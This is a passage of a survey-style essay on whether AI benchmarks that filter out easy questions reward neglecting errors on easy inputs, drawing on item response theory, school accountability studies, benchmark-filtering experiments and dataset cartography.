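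NAEP then replaced the full 2009 test with a series of research studies, which showed that the questions weren't testing the skills that most of the pupils had. Item writers produced new questions on the less complex skills in the existing framework, and pupils in both Puerto Rico and the mainland United States took them in 2011. Adding these questions to the usual ones let analysts calculate a scale score for Puerto Rico. The Nation's Report Card's *NAEP Mathematics in Puerto Rico* gives the averages as 182 for fourth-graders and 218 for eighth-graders in both 2011 and 2013. The thresholds for "Basic" were 214 and 262, and in 2013, 89% of fourth-graders and 95% of eighth-graders scored below them.

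The easier questions made it possible to measure how low the scores were, though the scores stayed low. The old test could not do this because, under the formula, an item that a pupil has a 5% chance of answering correctly gives less than a fifth as much information as one with a 50% chance. The board added the easier items because the pupils were weak at mathematics, not to catch occasional slips by strong ones.

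*Adaptive testing* is another way to test people of very different abilities. A computer chooses each question based on the answers so far, usually giving a harder one after a correct answer and an easier one after a wrong answer. Most people therefore spend most of the test on items near their own level. AERA and its partners note that adaptive tests generally need a larger proportion of very easy and very hard items in the bank than their population of test-takers would suggest, because the computer has to find suitable questions for people at the extremes. The easy items stay in the bank, but strong candidates seldom see them. Researchers have also built adaptive benchmarks for AI models, which raise the same question of how often strong test-takers see easy items.

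### The assumption that makes it safe

An examination board can safely leave out easy items to save time if people who can answer hard questions almost always answer easy ones, because it can then infer the easy results from the hard ones. Under the one-parameter formula, someone with a 50% chance of answering one item correctly has a 98.2% chance on an item four units easier and a 99.8% chance on one six units easier.

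This inference depends on the strong assumption that a single ability determines performance on every question. In the previous section's worked example, a developer raised accuracy on easy questions from 97% to 99.9% without changing it on hard ones. Under the one-parameter formula, that gain requires ability to rise by about 3.4 units, which would also raise accuracy on the hard questions from 30% to 93%. The formula therefore does not allow reliability on easy questions to improve without accuracy on hard ones improving too. If it can in reality, a score on hard questions will not reflect the improvement.

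The formula also assumes that the chance of success approaches 100% as ability rises. Real people misread questions and press the wrong key. Some psychometricians allow for this by adding a ceiling *d*:

*P* = *d* × logistic(*a*(*θ* − *b*)).

If *d* is 0.97, even the most able person fails an easy item 3% of the time. Hard items would be a poor way to estimate *d*, because a failure on one could come from either a slip or a lack of ability. The board would need many easy items, which provide almost no information about ability. A test designed to measure ability can therefore be very bad at measuring a failure rate, and vice versa.

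### Detecting people who break the pattern

Psychometricians use *person-fit statistics* to find people whose answers don't match the expected order. The simplest ranks the items by difficulty and counts the pairs in which someone missed the easier item but solved the harder one, called Guttman errors after the sociologist Louis Guttman.

Suppose a test has five items with difficulties −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Ana solves the three easiest and Ben solves the three hardest. Ana has no Guttman errors. Ben has six, since each of the two items he missed is easier than each of the three he solved. Both scored three out of five, so one-parameter IRT gives them the same estimated ability, about 0.59. At that ability, their chances of solving the five items, from easiest to hardest, are roughly 0.93, 0.83, 0.64, 0.40 and 0.20. Ana's pattern therefore has a probability of 0.93 × 0.83 × 0.64 × 0.60 × 0.80,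 or about 24%. Ben's has a probability of about 0.06%, which is about 400 times lower.

A widely used statistic, *l*_z, turns this into a standard score:

*l*_z = (ℓ − expected ℓ) / standard deviation of ℓ,

where ℓ is now the log-likelihood of the whole pattern. Ana's value is about +1.0 and Ben's is about −4.4. A large negative value tells the board that the person's score may not mean what it usually means. Ben may have copied the answers to the hard questions, started carelessly or misunderstood the instructions. The statistic cannot distinguish these causes, and with only five items its exact value means little, but a board could use it to decide whose answers to look at more closely.

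Person-fit methods work only if the test contains easy items that a strong candidate might miss. Once a board has removed these items, it can no longer check the assumption that justified removing them. Even a test with twenty easy items will often fail to reveal a small problem. A candidate who independently fails each one 3% of the time has a 54% chance of getting all twenty right.

### Do AI models break the assumption?

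Difficulty depends on whose scale one uses, and models clearly appear not to follow a scale fitted to people. If a single ability explained GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, the model would fail an item just four units easier about once in 2,200 attempts, and elementary questions should be easier still. On the elementary test by Kelly and colleagues, the model failed about once in 33 attempts. Adversarial filtering inflates that rate, and many of the questions involved reading pictures, which is a different skill from research mathematics.

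If difficulty is estimated from models' answers, the same picture questions may count as hard, and a strong model's failure on them would be consistent with IRT. A more relevant test for the worry about retired benchmarks would take questions that nearly all models answer correctly and look for strong models that miss them more often than their ability predicts. Person-fit statistics could identify such models from a table of models' answers. Released models' failures on older, easier benchmarks, which a later section covers, are also relevant, but a raw count of errors doesn't show whether there are more than IRT would predict.

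A board may pretest an item on hundreds of people, but Sun and colleagues estimated difficulties from 12 models. If 12 models each try an item once, with an independent 99% chance of answering correctly, there is an 89% chance that they all succeed. When they do, one-parameter IRT has no finite best estimate of the item's difficulty, because a lower estimate always fits the data better. Running each model several times helps, but models that share training data or methods may make the same mistakes, so 12 models can provide less evidence than 12 unrelated people.

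Licensing bodies typically require a course of education and supervised experience as well as an examination, so the examiners can leave out elementary material that candidates have already had to master. Developers can't assume that a new version of a model has kept the skills its predecessor showed on an easy test, because changes in training may have damaged them.

Anchor items are also harder to maintain for models. Examination boards go to court to protect their questions. After an employee of a test-preparation company tried to carry notes out of a US bar examination, investigators identified about 100 stolen items, and the National Conference of Bar Examiners sued the company for copyright infringement. Many AI benchmarks are public, so a new model may have been trained on the anchors. The anchors would then look easier than they are, and equating would shift every other score by the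 wrong amount.

Examiners drop easy questions largely because candidates have limited time and get tired. A model doesn't get tired, and a developer can run it on thousands of short, automatically marked questions for relatively little money. Twenty-five easy questions may help with ranking only as much as one medium question, but a developer who can afford to run them all can include both.

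## Natural experiments in schools: how teachers respond to what a test rewards

A developer able to run thousands of easy questions may still choose not to work on them. The response step of the claim is that people direct their effort towards whatever raises a score, and the clearest evidence for it comes from schools. Governments have sometimes attached penalties to a test that pupils were already taking. This creates a *natural experiment*, in which the incentives change for one group but not for an otherwise similar one, so researchers can compare the two.

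### Chicago before and after a pass threshold

The No Child Left Behind Act, a US federal law signed in January 2002, required states to test pupils and to penalize schools where too few reached a standard called "proficient". Illinois already had a state test, but its results had carried few consequences. In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach studied how Chicago's schools responded to the law. They compared fifth-graders who took the test in 2002, when results first counted under the law, with those who took it in 2001. Both groups had also taken the state test in third grade, before the law existed, so the researchers could compare pupils who had started from the same level.

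The study divided pupils into ten equal groups by third-grade achievement. Pupils in the middle groups scored roughly a tenth of a standard deviation higher than similar pupils had a year earlier, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Pupils in the bottom two groups did not gain, and the evidence for the highest achievers was mixed.

Chicago had introduced a similar policy in 1996, using a different test, and fifth-graders' scores changed in much the same way. Sixth-graders also had to reach a minimum score to move up a grade without attending summer school. That minimum was low enough for many weak pupils to reach, and low-achieving sixth-graders gained more than low-achieving fifth-graders. This suggests that how high the minimum was set influenced which pupils got more help.

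The comparison covers only two groups of pupils a year apart, so something else could have changed in Chicago's schools between 2001 and 2002. But a general improvement in teaching would not easily explain why the weakest pupils missed out on the gains. A bigger limitation is that the gains were measured on the test that carried the penalties, so they don't show how much pupils' wider knowledge improved.

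### Why a threshold directs effort

A school judged on its proficiency rate gains nothing when a pupil improves from very weak to weak, or from good to excellent. Riehl and Welch (2022), in *Accountability, test prep incentives, and the design of math and English exams*, turn this into a model of a teacher preparing a class for an examination. A pupil's skill on the day is

*θ* = *α* + *g*(*e*) × *h*(*α*\* − *α*),

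where *α* is the ability the pupil would have had without the extra preparation, *e* is the teacher's effort and *α*\* is the level at which the teacher pitches the lessons. The function *g* rises with effort, but by less and less. The function *h* shrinks as the lesson's level moves away from the pupil's own, so pupils who find the lessons much too easy or too hard learn little from them.

A teacher who wants as many pupils as possible to pass will usually pitch lessons near the level of borderline pupils. The teacher will also work harder if there are more of these pupils, or if a small gain in skill raises their chance of passing by more.

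New York's 2006 eighth-grade mathematics test shows how strong this second effect can be. For a borderline pupil, meaning one with a 50% chance of passing, that chance rose at a rate of 26 percentage points per 0.1 standard deviations of ability. If the chance of passing follows a logistic curve with that slope at its midpoint, raising a borderline pupil's ability by 0.1 standard deviations would add about 24 points. The same improvement would add about 1 point for a pupil who starts half a standard deviation below the borderline, and less than half a point for one who starts half a standard deviation above it.

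### How the difficulty of questions changes the incentive

The slope depends on the questions as well as the pass mark. It is steeper when a test has more questions, and when those questions separate strong and weak pupils more sharply, are harder to guess, and are close in difficulty to the ability of borderline pupils. Riehl and Welch collected technical reports on 122 examinations in six US states between 2000 and 2008 and used simulated pupils to compare the incentives in mathematics and English.

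| Average across the examinations | Mathematics | English |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 63% | 70% |
| Density of pupils at the pass mark | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Gain in a borderline pupil's chance of passing from 0.1 units of ability | 15 points | 13 points |
| Combined incentive to prepare pupils | 0.49 | 0.40 |

The last row, the density of pupils at the pass mark multiplied by the slope, is 22% higher for mathematics. The mathematics questions were harder on average, which brought them closer to the level of borderline pupils. Many English questions were too easy to affect whether those pupils passed.

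Teachers seem to have responded. Studies of school accountability, charter schools and differences between teachers typically find effects on mathematics scores about 50% larger than those on English scores. Riehl and Welch found that the gap was wider where the tests gave a stronger incentive to prepare for mathematics. When the ratio of the mathematics incentive to the English incentive was 10% higher, the corresponding ratio of effects was about 8% higher. In older research on class size, much of it from years when test scores had few consequences, effects were slightly smaller in mathematics than in English.

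This is the school evidence most relevant to a benchmark's mix of easy and hard questions, but it is a correlation across studies that may differ in other ways. Schools may have more influence over mathematics than over reading, since children learn much of their reading at home. Riehl and Welch accept that this probably explains part of the gap. They also assume, rather than observe, that teachers aim their lessons at borderline pupils.

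### Results from other places

Studies elsewhere disagree about whether schools neglect pupils far from the threshold. *Status versus Growth* (Ladd and Lauen, 2009) followed pupils in North Carolina for ten years. The federal law judged schools on *status*, meaning how many pupils were proficient, while a state program judged them on *growth*, meaning how much pupils had improved. Pupils below the proficiency mark gained under both kinds of pressure, and there was little sign that schools ignored the weakest. But status-based pressure, unlike growth-based pressure, lowered the reading scores of higher-performing pupils.

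Springer (2008), in *The influence of an NCLB accountability plan*, found that in schools that had failed to meet the federal law's requirements, pupils below the proficiency mark made larger gains than expected, and high-performing pupils did no worse as a result. The schools may have worked harder overall or used their time better, so they could help one group without taking time from another.

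Pupils who would pass anyway are the closest school counterparts of the nearly solved questions on retired benchmarks. For these pupils, Chicago's results were mixed, North Carolina's showed a loss in reading under one of two schemes, and Springer's showed no loss. The clearest sign of neglect in Chicago was among the weakest pupils, who correspond to questions that models almost never get right.

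### Score inflation

Teachers can also raise scores by concentrating on the topics and question formats they expect on the test. *Score inflation* is a rise in scores that exceeds the rise in the knowledge the test is meant to measure. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, looked for it in a large urban school district that pressured schools to raise their results. The district had replaced one commercial test with another a few years earlier. Average mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived, then recovered over the next few years.

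The researchers gave other tests to random samples of pupils. One was a parallel form of the current test, with different questions built to the same plan. It let the researchers check whether pupils were simply trying less hard on a test that didn't count. Another was the test the district had used before. *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, a co-author's account in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a further test that the team wrote to cover the current test's objectives one by one, but with questions in different formats.

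Pupils did much worse on the unfamiliar tests. In mathematics, their scores on the district's old test were about half a school year below their scores on the current one. Much of the recovery since the switch had therefore come from learning the new test, and pupils had become worse at the old one after the district stopped using it. Retiring a benchmark could have the same effect on models, although the 1991 study compared tests that differed in content and format, not in their mix of difficulty.

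Which material benefits depends on the test. Brian Jacob's 2005 study of Chicago's 1996 policy found larger mathematics gains on questions about computation and basic number concepts than on more complex problems. Critics of school testing often complain that teachers drill basic skills too much. The worry about AI benchmarks is the opposite, but both assume that people work on what the test rewards.

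### When announcing a test's content helps

If teachers concentrate on what they expect a test to cover, one remedy is to keep its content secret. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, explains when this works by comparing testing to traffic policing. Police can patrol only part of a road. If they announce where, drivers slow down there and speed elsewhere. If they keep the locations secret, drivers could be caught anywhere on the road, but the chance at any one point may be too small to slow anyone down.

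The same reasoning applies to pupils. Suppose a course has *n* topics and a test covers *m* of them. A pupil earns a reward *R* for each tested topic they have learned, and learning a topic takes effort *c*. If the school announces the tested topics, the pupil learns those *m* topics whenever *R* is greater than *c*. If the school chooses them at random and keeps them secret, the expected reward for learning a topic is only *Rm*/*n*, so the pupil learns all *n* topics if *Rm*/*n* is greater than *c*, and none otherwise.

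If a test covers 20 of 100 topics and pupils earn a reward of 10 for each tested topic they learn, the expected reward is 2 per topic when the school keeps the list secret. A pupil who finds learning easy, with effort equivalent to 1 per topic, learns all 100 topics if the list is secret but only 20 if the school announces it. A pupil whose effort is equivalent to 5 per topic learns nothing if the list is secret and 20 topics if the school announces it. Lazear therefore recommends announcing the exact requirements to pupils who find learning hard, because they would otherwise learn nothing.

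Keeping a benchmark's questions private gives less protection when developers know the questions will be hard. They can't prepare for particular questions, but they know that making the model more reliable on elementary requests will raise its score by almost nothing. To encourage improvement at every level of difficulty, the benchmark would need a real chance of including easy questions and enough reward for answering them correctly. Even then, a developer facing thousands of unrelated small faults might find that looking for each one takes too much work. Lazear's model implies that publishing a list of faults would do more good in that case, though developers might fix only the faults on the list.

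### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

Chicago's results provide little evidence about the spillovers in the multitask model, because teachers there divided their effort among different children, and an hour spent with one child does not usually make another forget something. A developer divides effort among kinds of input to a single model, and training on any of them changes parameters that also process the others. The score-inflation study is a closer match to the developer's situation because the same pupils learned both the tested and the untested material.

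A benchmark average also has no pass mark, so it gives developers no sharp incentive to concentrate on borderline cases. North Carolina's growth scheme gave schools credit for improvement, which made it more like an average than the federal threshold was, and higher-performing pupils did not lose out under it. Chicago's results therefore probably overstate how strongly an ordinary benchmark diverts effort.

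Scoring by average accuracy still gives developers a weaker version of the same incentive when they improve a model's general ability. Under the one-parameter IRT formula, a gain of 0.1 units in ability adds about 2.5 points to accuracy on an item the model gets right half the time, but only 0.1 points on an item it gets right 99% of the time. Competition can also create something like a pass mark, because a company that wants to advertise first place on a leaderboard gains much more from an improvement that moves it into first place than from one that leaves it in second.

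Customers can leave an AI company more easily than most families can change public schools. The federal law could also force a persistently failing school to replace its staff, while no government closes an AI company for a low benchmark score. Both differences suggest that benchmarks influence developers less than accountability tests influence schools. But customers have less influence where failures are rare or hard to notice, as many of the remaining failures on easy inputs may be.

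A school has a fixed number of teaching hours, so extra time for one group of students usually comes from another. But a growing AI company can spend money on more people and computing power for hard problems without cutting its work on easy ones.

### What the school results would predict for AI

If developers responded as Chicago's schools did, accuracy would improve most from one model to the next on items that the earlier model got right about half the time, and little on items that it almost always or almost never got right. That pattern alone would be weak evidence, because accuracy on nearly solved items has little room to rise anyway. Error rates would be more informative. If the comparison holds, errors on easy items should fall more slowly after developers stop watching a benchmark than before, even if models' general ability keeps improving at the same pace.

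North Carolina's results imply that models' performance on easy inputs would be more likely to fall where developers were trying to reach a fixed mark or overtake a rival than where they earned credit for every improvement. If models resembled the pupils in the score-inflation study, they would gain less on a new test than on the benchmark developers watched, even if the two had the same content and difficulty and differed only in format. Researchers could check this by giving models both a retired test and a newly written equivalent, much as Koretz and colleagues did with pupils.

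Riehl and Welch's results suggest that a benchmark's influence depends on how hard it is for current models. As more of its items became easy for models, developers would start losing interest in the remaining errors before anyone officially retired it.

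## Experiments on test sets: what removing easy items does to scores and rankings

Even if developers respond to scores as teachers do, the mix of questions matters only if it changes the results they watch. To measure this, researchers remove the easy questions from a test and see how existing models' scores and rankings change. Because the models stay the same, these experiments provide evidence about the weight step of the claim but not about developers' behaviour.

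### How builders filter out easy items

Some early filters changed the incorrect options in multiple-choice questions. For SWAG, a 2018 test of common sense, and its 2019 successor HellaSwag, Rowan Zellers and colleagues used text generators to write incorrect options, then replaced those that a model could easily identify. HellaSwag used stronger models for this.

AFLite, which Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes whole questions instead. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, set out its steps:

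1. Train a language model, called the *adversary*, on separate examples of the task, and use it to turn each question into a list of numbers.
2. Split the remaining questions at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one part and have it predict the answers to the other part.
3. Give each question a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were correct.
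4. Remove the most predictable questions, up to a fixed number per round, as long as their scores reach a chosen threshold.
5. Repeat until a round removes fewer questions than the fixed number or the set has shrunk to its target size.

If the classifiers predict a question's answer 20 times and are right 18 times, the question's score is 0.9. With a threshold of 0.75, AFLite could remove it.

Builders of newer benchmarks often use a simpler method. They test a panel of models on every candidate question and drop the questions that too many models answer correctly. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) gives three examples. The builders of MMLU-Pro started largely from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. One criterion for including a programming task in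 BigCodeBench-Hard is that fewer than half of a panel of models solve it. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions written by experts, also excludes questions that too many models can answer.

A vote of this kind removes almost every nearly solved question. Suppose eight models each have the same chance of answering a question correctly, independently of one another. Under MMLU-Pro's rule, a question stays in the test 99% of the time if that chance is 20%, and 64% of the time if it is 50%. If it is 97%, the question has about one chance in 20,000 of staying. The filtered test therefore captures almost none of the few errors that models still make on easy questions.

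However, which questions count as easy depends on which models are tested. Schmidt (2026), in *ActuBench*, generated 200 questions on actuarial science and kept the 100 on which the evaluated models had the lowest average accuracy. The 50 models in the final results included many small ones, which lowered the averages. The easiest question kept had an average accuracy of 94.1%, and four models scored 98% on the 100 questions.

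### How far scores fall

Phang and colleagues applied AFLite with 18 different adversaries to four existing tests. MNLI and SNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Cosmos QA and SocialIQA ask multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The team trained the classifiers only on separate training examples so that the test questions would not influence them.

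All the models scored lower on the filtered tests, and stronger adversaries generally lowered scores further. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Scores fell less on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where they had been lower to begin with. On three of the four tests, however, the weakest models did slightly better as the adversary became stronger.

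A model can score low on a filtered test and very high on ordinary inputs. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) measured both in *M-GATE*. In their benchmark, models judge whether sentences in 30 languages contain a grammatical error. Professional linguists wrote the sentences, and a sentence qualified only if at least two of five models misjudged it. Other linguists then checked the sentences, and the team kept 100 of the hardest for each language, half of them with errors.

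The main score was the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect judgment and 0 for guessing. Even with each of the 53 models at its best setting, 29 scored 0 or below, and the highest score was 0.36. The team also tested models on sentences that linguists had written and checked but nobody had selected for difficulty. Models that had been near chance scored between 0.68 and 0.94 on these sentences. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.36 to 0.94, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 0.18 to 0.90.

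When half the sentences contain errors and a model misses errors as often as it flags correct sentences, the Matthews correlation equals twice the accuracy minus one. Under those conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores would correspond to accuracies of 68% on the selected sentences and 97% on the ordinary ones. Improving only on ordinary sentences would not change a model's main score on M-GATE.

### Why a model's own vote cannot help it

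Filtering lowers some models' scores more than others'. Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full tests with its rank after an adversary built on the same pretrained model had filtered them. All but the weakest models fell several places, and none rose.

For panel votes, Li proves that a model's own vote can never raise its score. Suppose four models vote, and the builders keep a question if at most one of them solves it. Model A's vote matters only when exactly one of the other three has solved the question. In that case, the builders keep the question if A gets it wrong and remove it if A gets it right, so A's vote cannot raise its score.

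The size of the penalty comes from comparing A's score on two sets of questions, one chosen with A on the panel and one with an outside model in its place. Let *e* be the number of questions that stay only when A votes, and *l* the number that stay only when the outsider votes. A gets all *e* of the former wrong and all *l* of the others right. If the panel with A keeps *N* questions, and *s* is A's score on the questions the other panel keeps, A's own vote costs it

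[*e* × *s* + *l* × (1 − *s*)] / *N*.

This cannot be negative. For example, if both panels keep 100 questions and *e* and *l* are both 5, a model A that scores 30% when the outsider votes scores 25% when A votes instead. The result holds for any panel and any threshold, as long as the same answers are used for voting and scoring.

To measure the penalty, Li drew random panels of models from archived results on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. The average penalty was 4.07 points with panels of 8 and 0.39 points with panels of 96. In a larger panel, one model's vote is less likely to decide whether a question stays. On MMLU, under MMLU-Pro's rule, the penalty was 6.48 points with 8 models and 1.03 with 64.

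A benchmark's builders may rerun the panel models before publishing their scores, and the mathematical guarantee does not cover the new answers. BigCodeBench presents its tasks in two prompt formats, so Li had panels of eight models vote with answers from one format and scored them with answers from the other. The penalty shrank from 4.05 points to 1.24. Much of the penalty therefore came from the particular answers the models gave when they voted.

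Selecting questions with a panel of models can also lower the scores of related models that did not vote. When four of the eight models on a BigCodeBench panel came from one line, non-voting models from that line scored 0.66 points lower, relative to similar models from other lines, than they did with a more varied panel. Burkert and colleagues found the same tendency in M-GATE when they rescored every model on only the sentences that would have qualified without a given family's votes. The Matthews correlation of Meta's models rose by 0.11 relative to the rest, and those of DeepSeek's and xAI's models rose by 0.07. The families at the top of the table, Google's and OpenAI's, hardly changed. The team had left flagship models off the panel to avoid selecting questions for the particular weaknesses of the models that would lead the leaderboard.

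A strong model can still do well on a benchmark it helped screen. *ARCH-B* (Parikh and García del Castillo y López, 2026) used four models to screen questions about matching photographs of buildings with architectural drawings. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, scored 78% on the finished benchmark and came fourth out of 25 models.

### What happens to rankings

Removing a question that every model answers correctly cannot change the models' ranking. Suppose two models answer 900 and 880 of 1,000 questions correctly, and both get the same 800 easy ones right. Without those 800, they score 100 and 80 out of 200. The lead grows from 2 percentage points to 10, but it is still 20 questions. A statistical test that compares the models question by question uses only the questions that exactly one of them answers correctly, so it gives the same result before and after the removal.

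Li cites a 2026 study that illustrates this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Statistical tests could not separate any neighbouring pair among the top thirty entries. When the entries were rescored on only the problems that some but not all of the top twenty had solved, the spread of scores widened and three neighbouring pairs swapped places, but the tests still could not separate any of them.

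Filters usually also remove questions that some of the evaluated models get wrong, so they can change rankings. In the experiments by Phang and colleagues, the order of the 18 models varied with the choice of adversary, even among models that did not share the adversary's pretrained base. Strong adversaries disrupted the rankings most on MNLI and SNLI, where they lowered all the scores to near chance. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, stronger models still tended to rank higher.

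This difference suggests that much of the instability was noise. After the strongest filters, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on MNLI and SNLI. If 18 models were spread evenly over those ten points, neighbours would be about 0.6 points apart. On a test of 1,000 questions, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a slightly different sample of questions could easily reorder neighbouring models. Phang and colleagues offer this explanation, and also say that filtered tests may be unreliable for comparing models.

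Li's analysis of MMLU-Pro helps separate the two. It uses archived answers to the original MMLU questions from a public leaderboard to compare how models rank on all the questions with how they rank on the 6,580 that MMLU-Pro retained. The main comparison covers five of the eight models used to filter the questions and 70 others not derived from any of the eight. Since any smaller test will change some rankings, Li also drew random sets of questions with the same number per subject as the retained set. The study also compares the 148-task BigCodeBench-Hard with the full BigCodeBench.

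| Comparison | Pairs of models | Pairs that changed order | Range for random sets of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 11,628 | 935 | 615–975 |
| MMLU-Pro, all 75 models | 2,775 | 261 | 16–39 |
| MMLU-Pro, models scoring at least 30% on the retained questions | 595 | 7 | 1–8 |

Over 9% of the model pairs in the full MMLU comparison changed order, far more than with random sets, but most of the excess involved models that scored close to what guessing would give. The 31 unrelated models that scored below 40% on all of MMLU scored between 24.2% and 27.3% on the retained questions, where guessing gives 25%. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the retained questions, only about 1% of pairs changed order, no more than chance would produce. Li chose the 30% cut-off after seeing the results, so this finding is more tentative.

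Harder questions explain only part of the excess. Li drew further random sets that matched the retained questions in subject, estimated difficulty and which option was correct. Of 1,191 pairs of unrelated models, 113 changed order on the retained questions, compared with 46 to 63 on the matched sets. Again, pairs of models scoring clearly above guessing showed no excess. The matched sets were still slightly easier, and MMLU-Pro's builders had reviewed the questions after the vote, so the remaining difference could have causes other than the panel.

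Models can swap places by chance, so Li also looked for reversals that were statistically significant on both sets of questions. Li found none among the 75 models or in BigCodeBench-Hard, but found 36 after adding 79 models derived from the panel members. In all 36, the model that fell behind was a descendant of Llama 2, an older Meta model whose line had held four of the eight votes.

Filtering therefore mostly left the ranking intact among models that scored well above guessing. Sun and colleagues likewise found modest changes when they evened out the difficulty of mathematics benchmarks. Models that do better on hard questions tend to do better on easier ones too, as expected if a single underlying ability determines performance on both. The filtered test usually works almost as well for finding out which of several models is generally stronger.

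This is weaker evidence against the worry about easy questions than it may seem. MMLU was far from solved for many of the models in Li's comparison, so most of the removed questions were not ones that every model answered correctly 97% of the time. Even on a test with many such questions, fixing the remaining errors adds little to the score, as the earlier worked example showed, and would seldom change the order of models that are several points apart. A weakness that all developers have neglected equally would not affect the ranking at all, even if every model fails easy inputs more often than it should.

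### Why filtering keeps faulty questions

A model can appear to fail a question because the official answer is wrong or the wording is ambiguous. A filter that keeps the questions models fail therefore keeps most of the faulty ones and discards many of the sound ones. Old, easy benchmarks contain faulty questions too, but filtering increases the faulty share.

Suppose 5% of candidate questions have a wrong official answer. A model answers 80% of the sound questions correctly and matches the official answer on 5% of the faulty ones. If the builders keep only the questions the model appears to miss, 20% of the remaining questions are faulty. If the model instead answers 95% of the sound questions correctly, the share rises to 50%. Builders who filter with stronger models therefore need to check the remaining questions more carefully.

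In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for such faults in six physics benchmarks, including the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. They selected 98 of its 202 text-only questions because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed them on every attempt. Physicists checked the questions in their own subfields and attributed 86 of the failures to faults in the question or official answer, 4 to the automatic grader, and only 8 to the model's own mistakes.

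After the team excluded the faulty questions, the model's average score over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Most of this rise comes from dividing by fewer questions. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 95 correct answers, which would be 82% of the remaining 116. The corrected score therefore depends on whether the physicists were right to exclude those 86 questions. They checked only questions that the model had persistently failed, so the remaining set could still include faulty questions on which the model happened to match the official answer.

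CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions in condensed matter physics, provides a cleaner comparison because the experts repaired 29 questions and removed only one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% after these changes. In a different benchmark, CritPt, an expert repaired one question by specifying which of two conventions to use for the energy of a magnetic system, because the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

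Other audits of Humanity's Last Exam found similar problems. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. Ansari and colleagues also cite HLE-Verified, a 2026 project in which scores rose substantially after experts corrected the questions.

These audits do not show how many of the faults are due to filtering. At least 43% of the physics questions were faulty, compared with at least 13% to 26% in samples from three benchmarks that drew on existing exercises or student-written problems. If filtering concentrates faults, we would expect a difference in this direction. But the questions in Humanity's Last Exam are also newer and more specialized, so their writers may have made more mistakes to begin with.

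Two other studies support the mechanism. Phang and colleagues found that human annotators agreed less about the answers to questions that survived stronger AFLite filters. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) describes an automatic generator that discards questions its own model can solve. Human raters judged only 76% of the resulting questions and answers valid, although about a third of the errors came from out-of-date source data.

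Faulty questions also affect what a benchmark rewards. If a question's official answer is wrong, a model that improves at physics gains nothing on it and may lose a point it used to get by giving the same wrong answer. Unless it matched some of the wrong official answers, a model that answered every sound physics question in Humanity's Last Exam correctly would score no more than about 57%. The remaining questions can't measure improvement on either easy or hard material.

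Human review after filtering can remove many of these faults. Parikh and García del Castillo y López started with 2,200 generated questions and kept 1,013 that at most half of their screening models answered correctly. They warned that questions every model missed might be difficult, ambiguous or invalid. Two researchers then reviewed each question in the final set of 354, rejecting any that either considered unsolvable.

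M-GATE needed a similar check because its linguists were paid only for sentences that misled the models, which gave them a reason to submit doubtful ones. Two other linguists reviewed each sentence without seeing which models it had misled, and a single objection excluded it. They rejected about one sentence in six.

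## Supervised training experiments: dataset cartography and adversarial data

The experiments on test sets did not change the models, so they could not show whether work on hard questions damages performance on easy ones, which is the trade-off step of the claim. To test that step, researchers have to change what a model learns from. Most of the studies in this section use *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a pretrained model further on questions with correct answers. They vary the difficulty of the training examples rather than of a benchmark, so their results bear on the claim only if developers choose training examples to match the hard benchmarks they want to do well on.

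### How dataset cartography sorts examples

Much of this work builds on a method that Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, developed for sorting training examples by how a model's predictions on them behave during training. Training usually passes through the whole dataset several times, and each pass is called an epoch. After each epoch *e*, the researchers record *p*ₑ, the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Over *E* epochs, an example's *confidence* is the mean of these probabilities, and its *variability* is their standard deviation:

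*μ* = (1/*E*) Σ *p*ₑ

*σ* = √[(1/*E*) Σ (*p*ₑ − *μ*)²]

Here are three invented examples over five epochs:

| Example | Probability of the correct answer | Confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 | Easy to learn |
| B | 0.20, 0.70, 0.30, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | Ambiguous |
| C | 0.05, 0.10, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.03 | Hard to learn |

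The model always gets A right and C wrong, while its answer to B keeps changing. Plotting every example by its variability and confidence gives a *data map*. On Swayamdipta and colleagues' maps, most examples fell in the easy-to-learn region. The regions describe one model's behaviour, so the same example may fall in a different region for another model.

### What each region contributes to training

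The main experiment used WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 training sentences, each with a blank that the model fills using one of two nouns or names. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on different thirds of the data. They tested it on held-out WinoGrande questions and on the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older set of similar questions from a different source.

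| Training examples | Accuracy on WinoGrande | Accuracy on the older test |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

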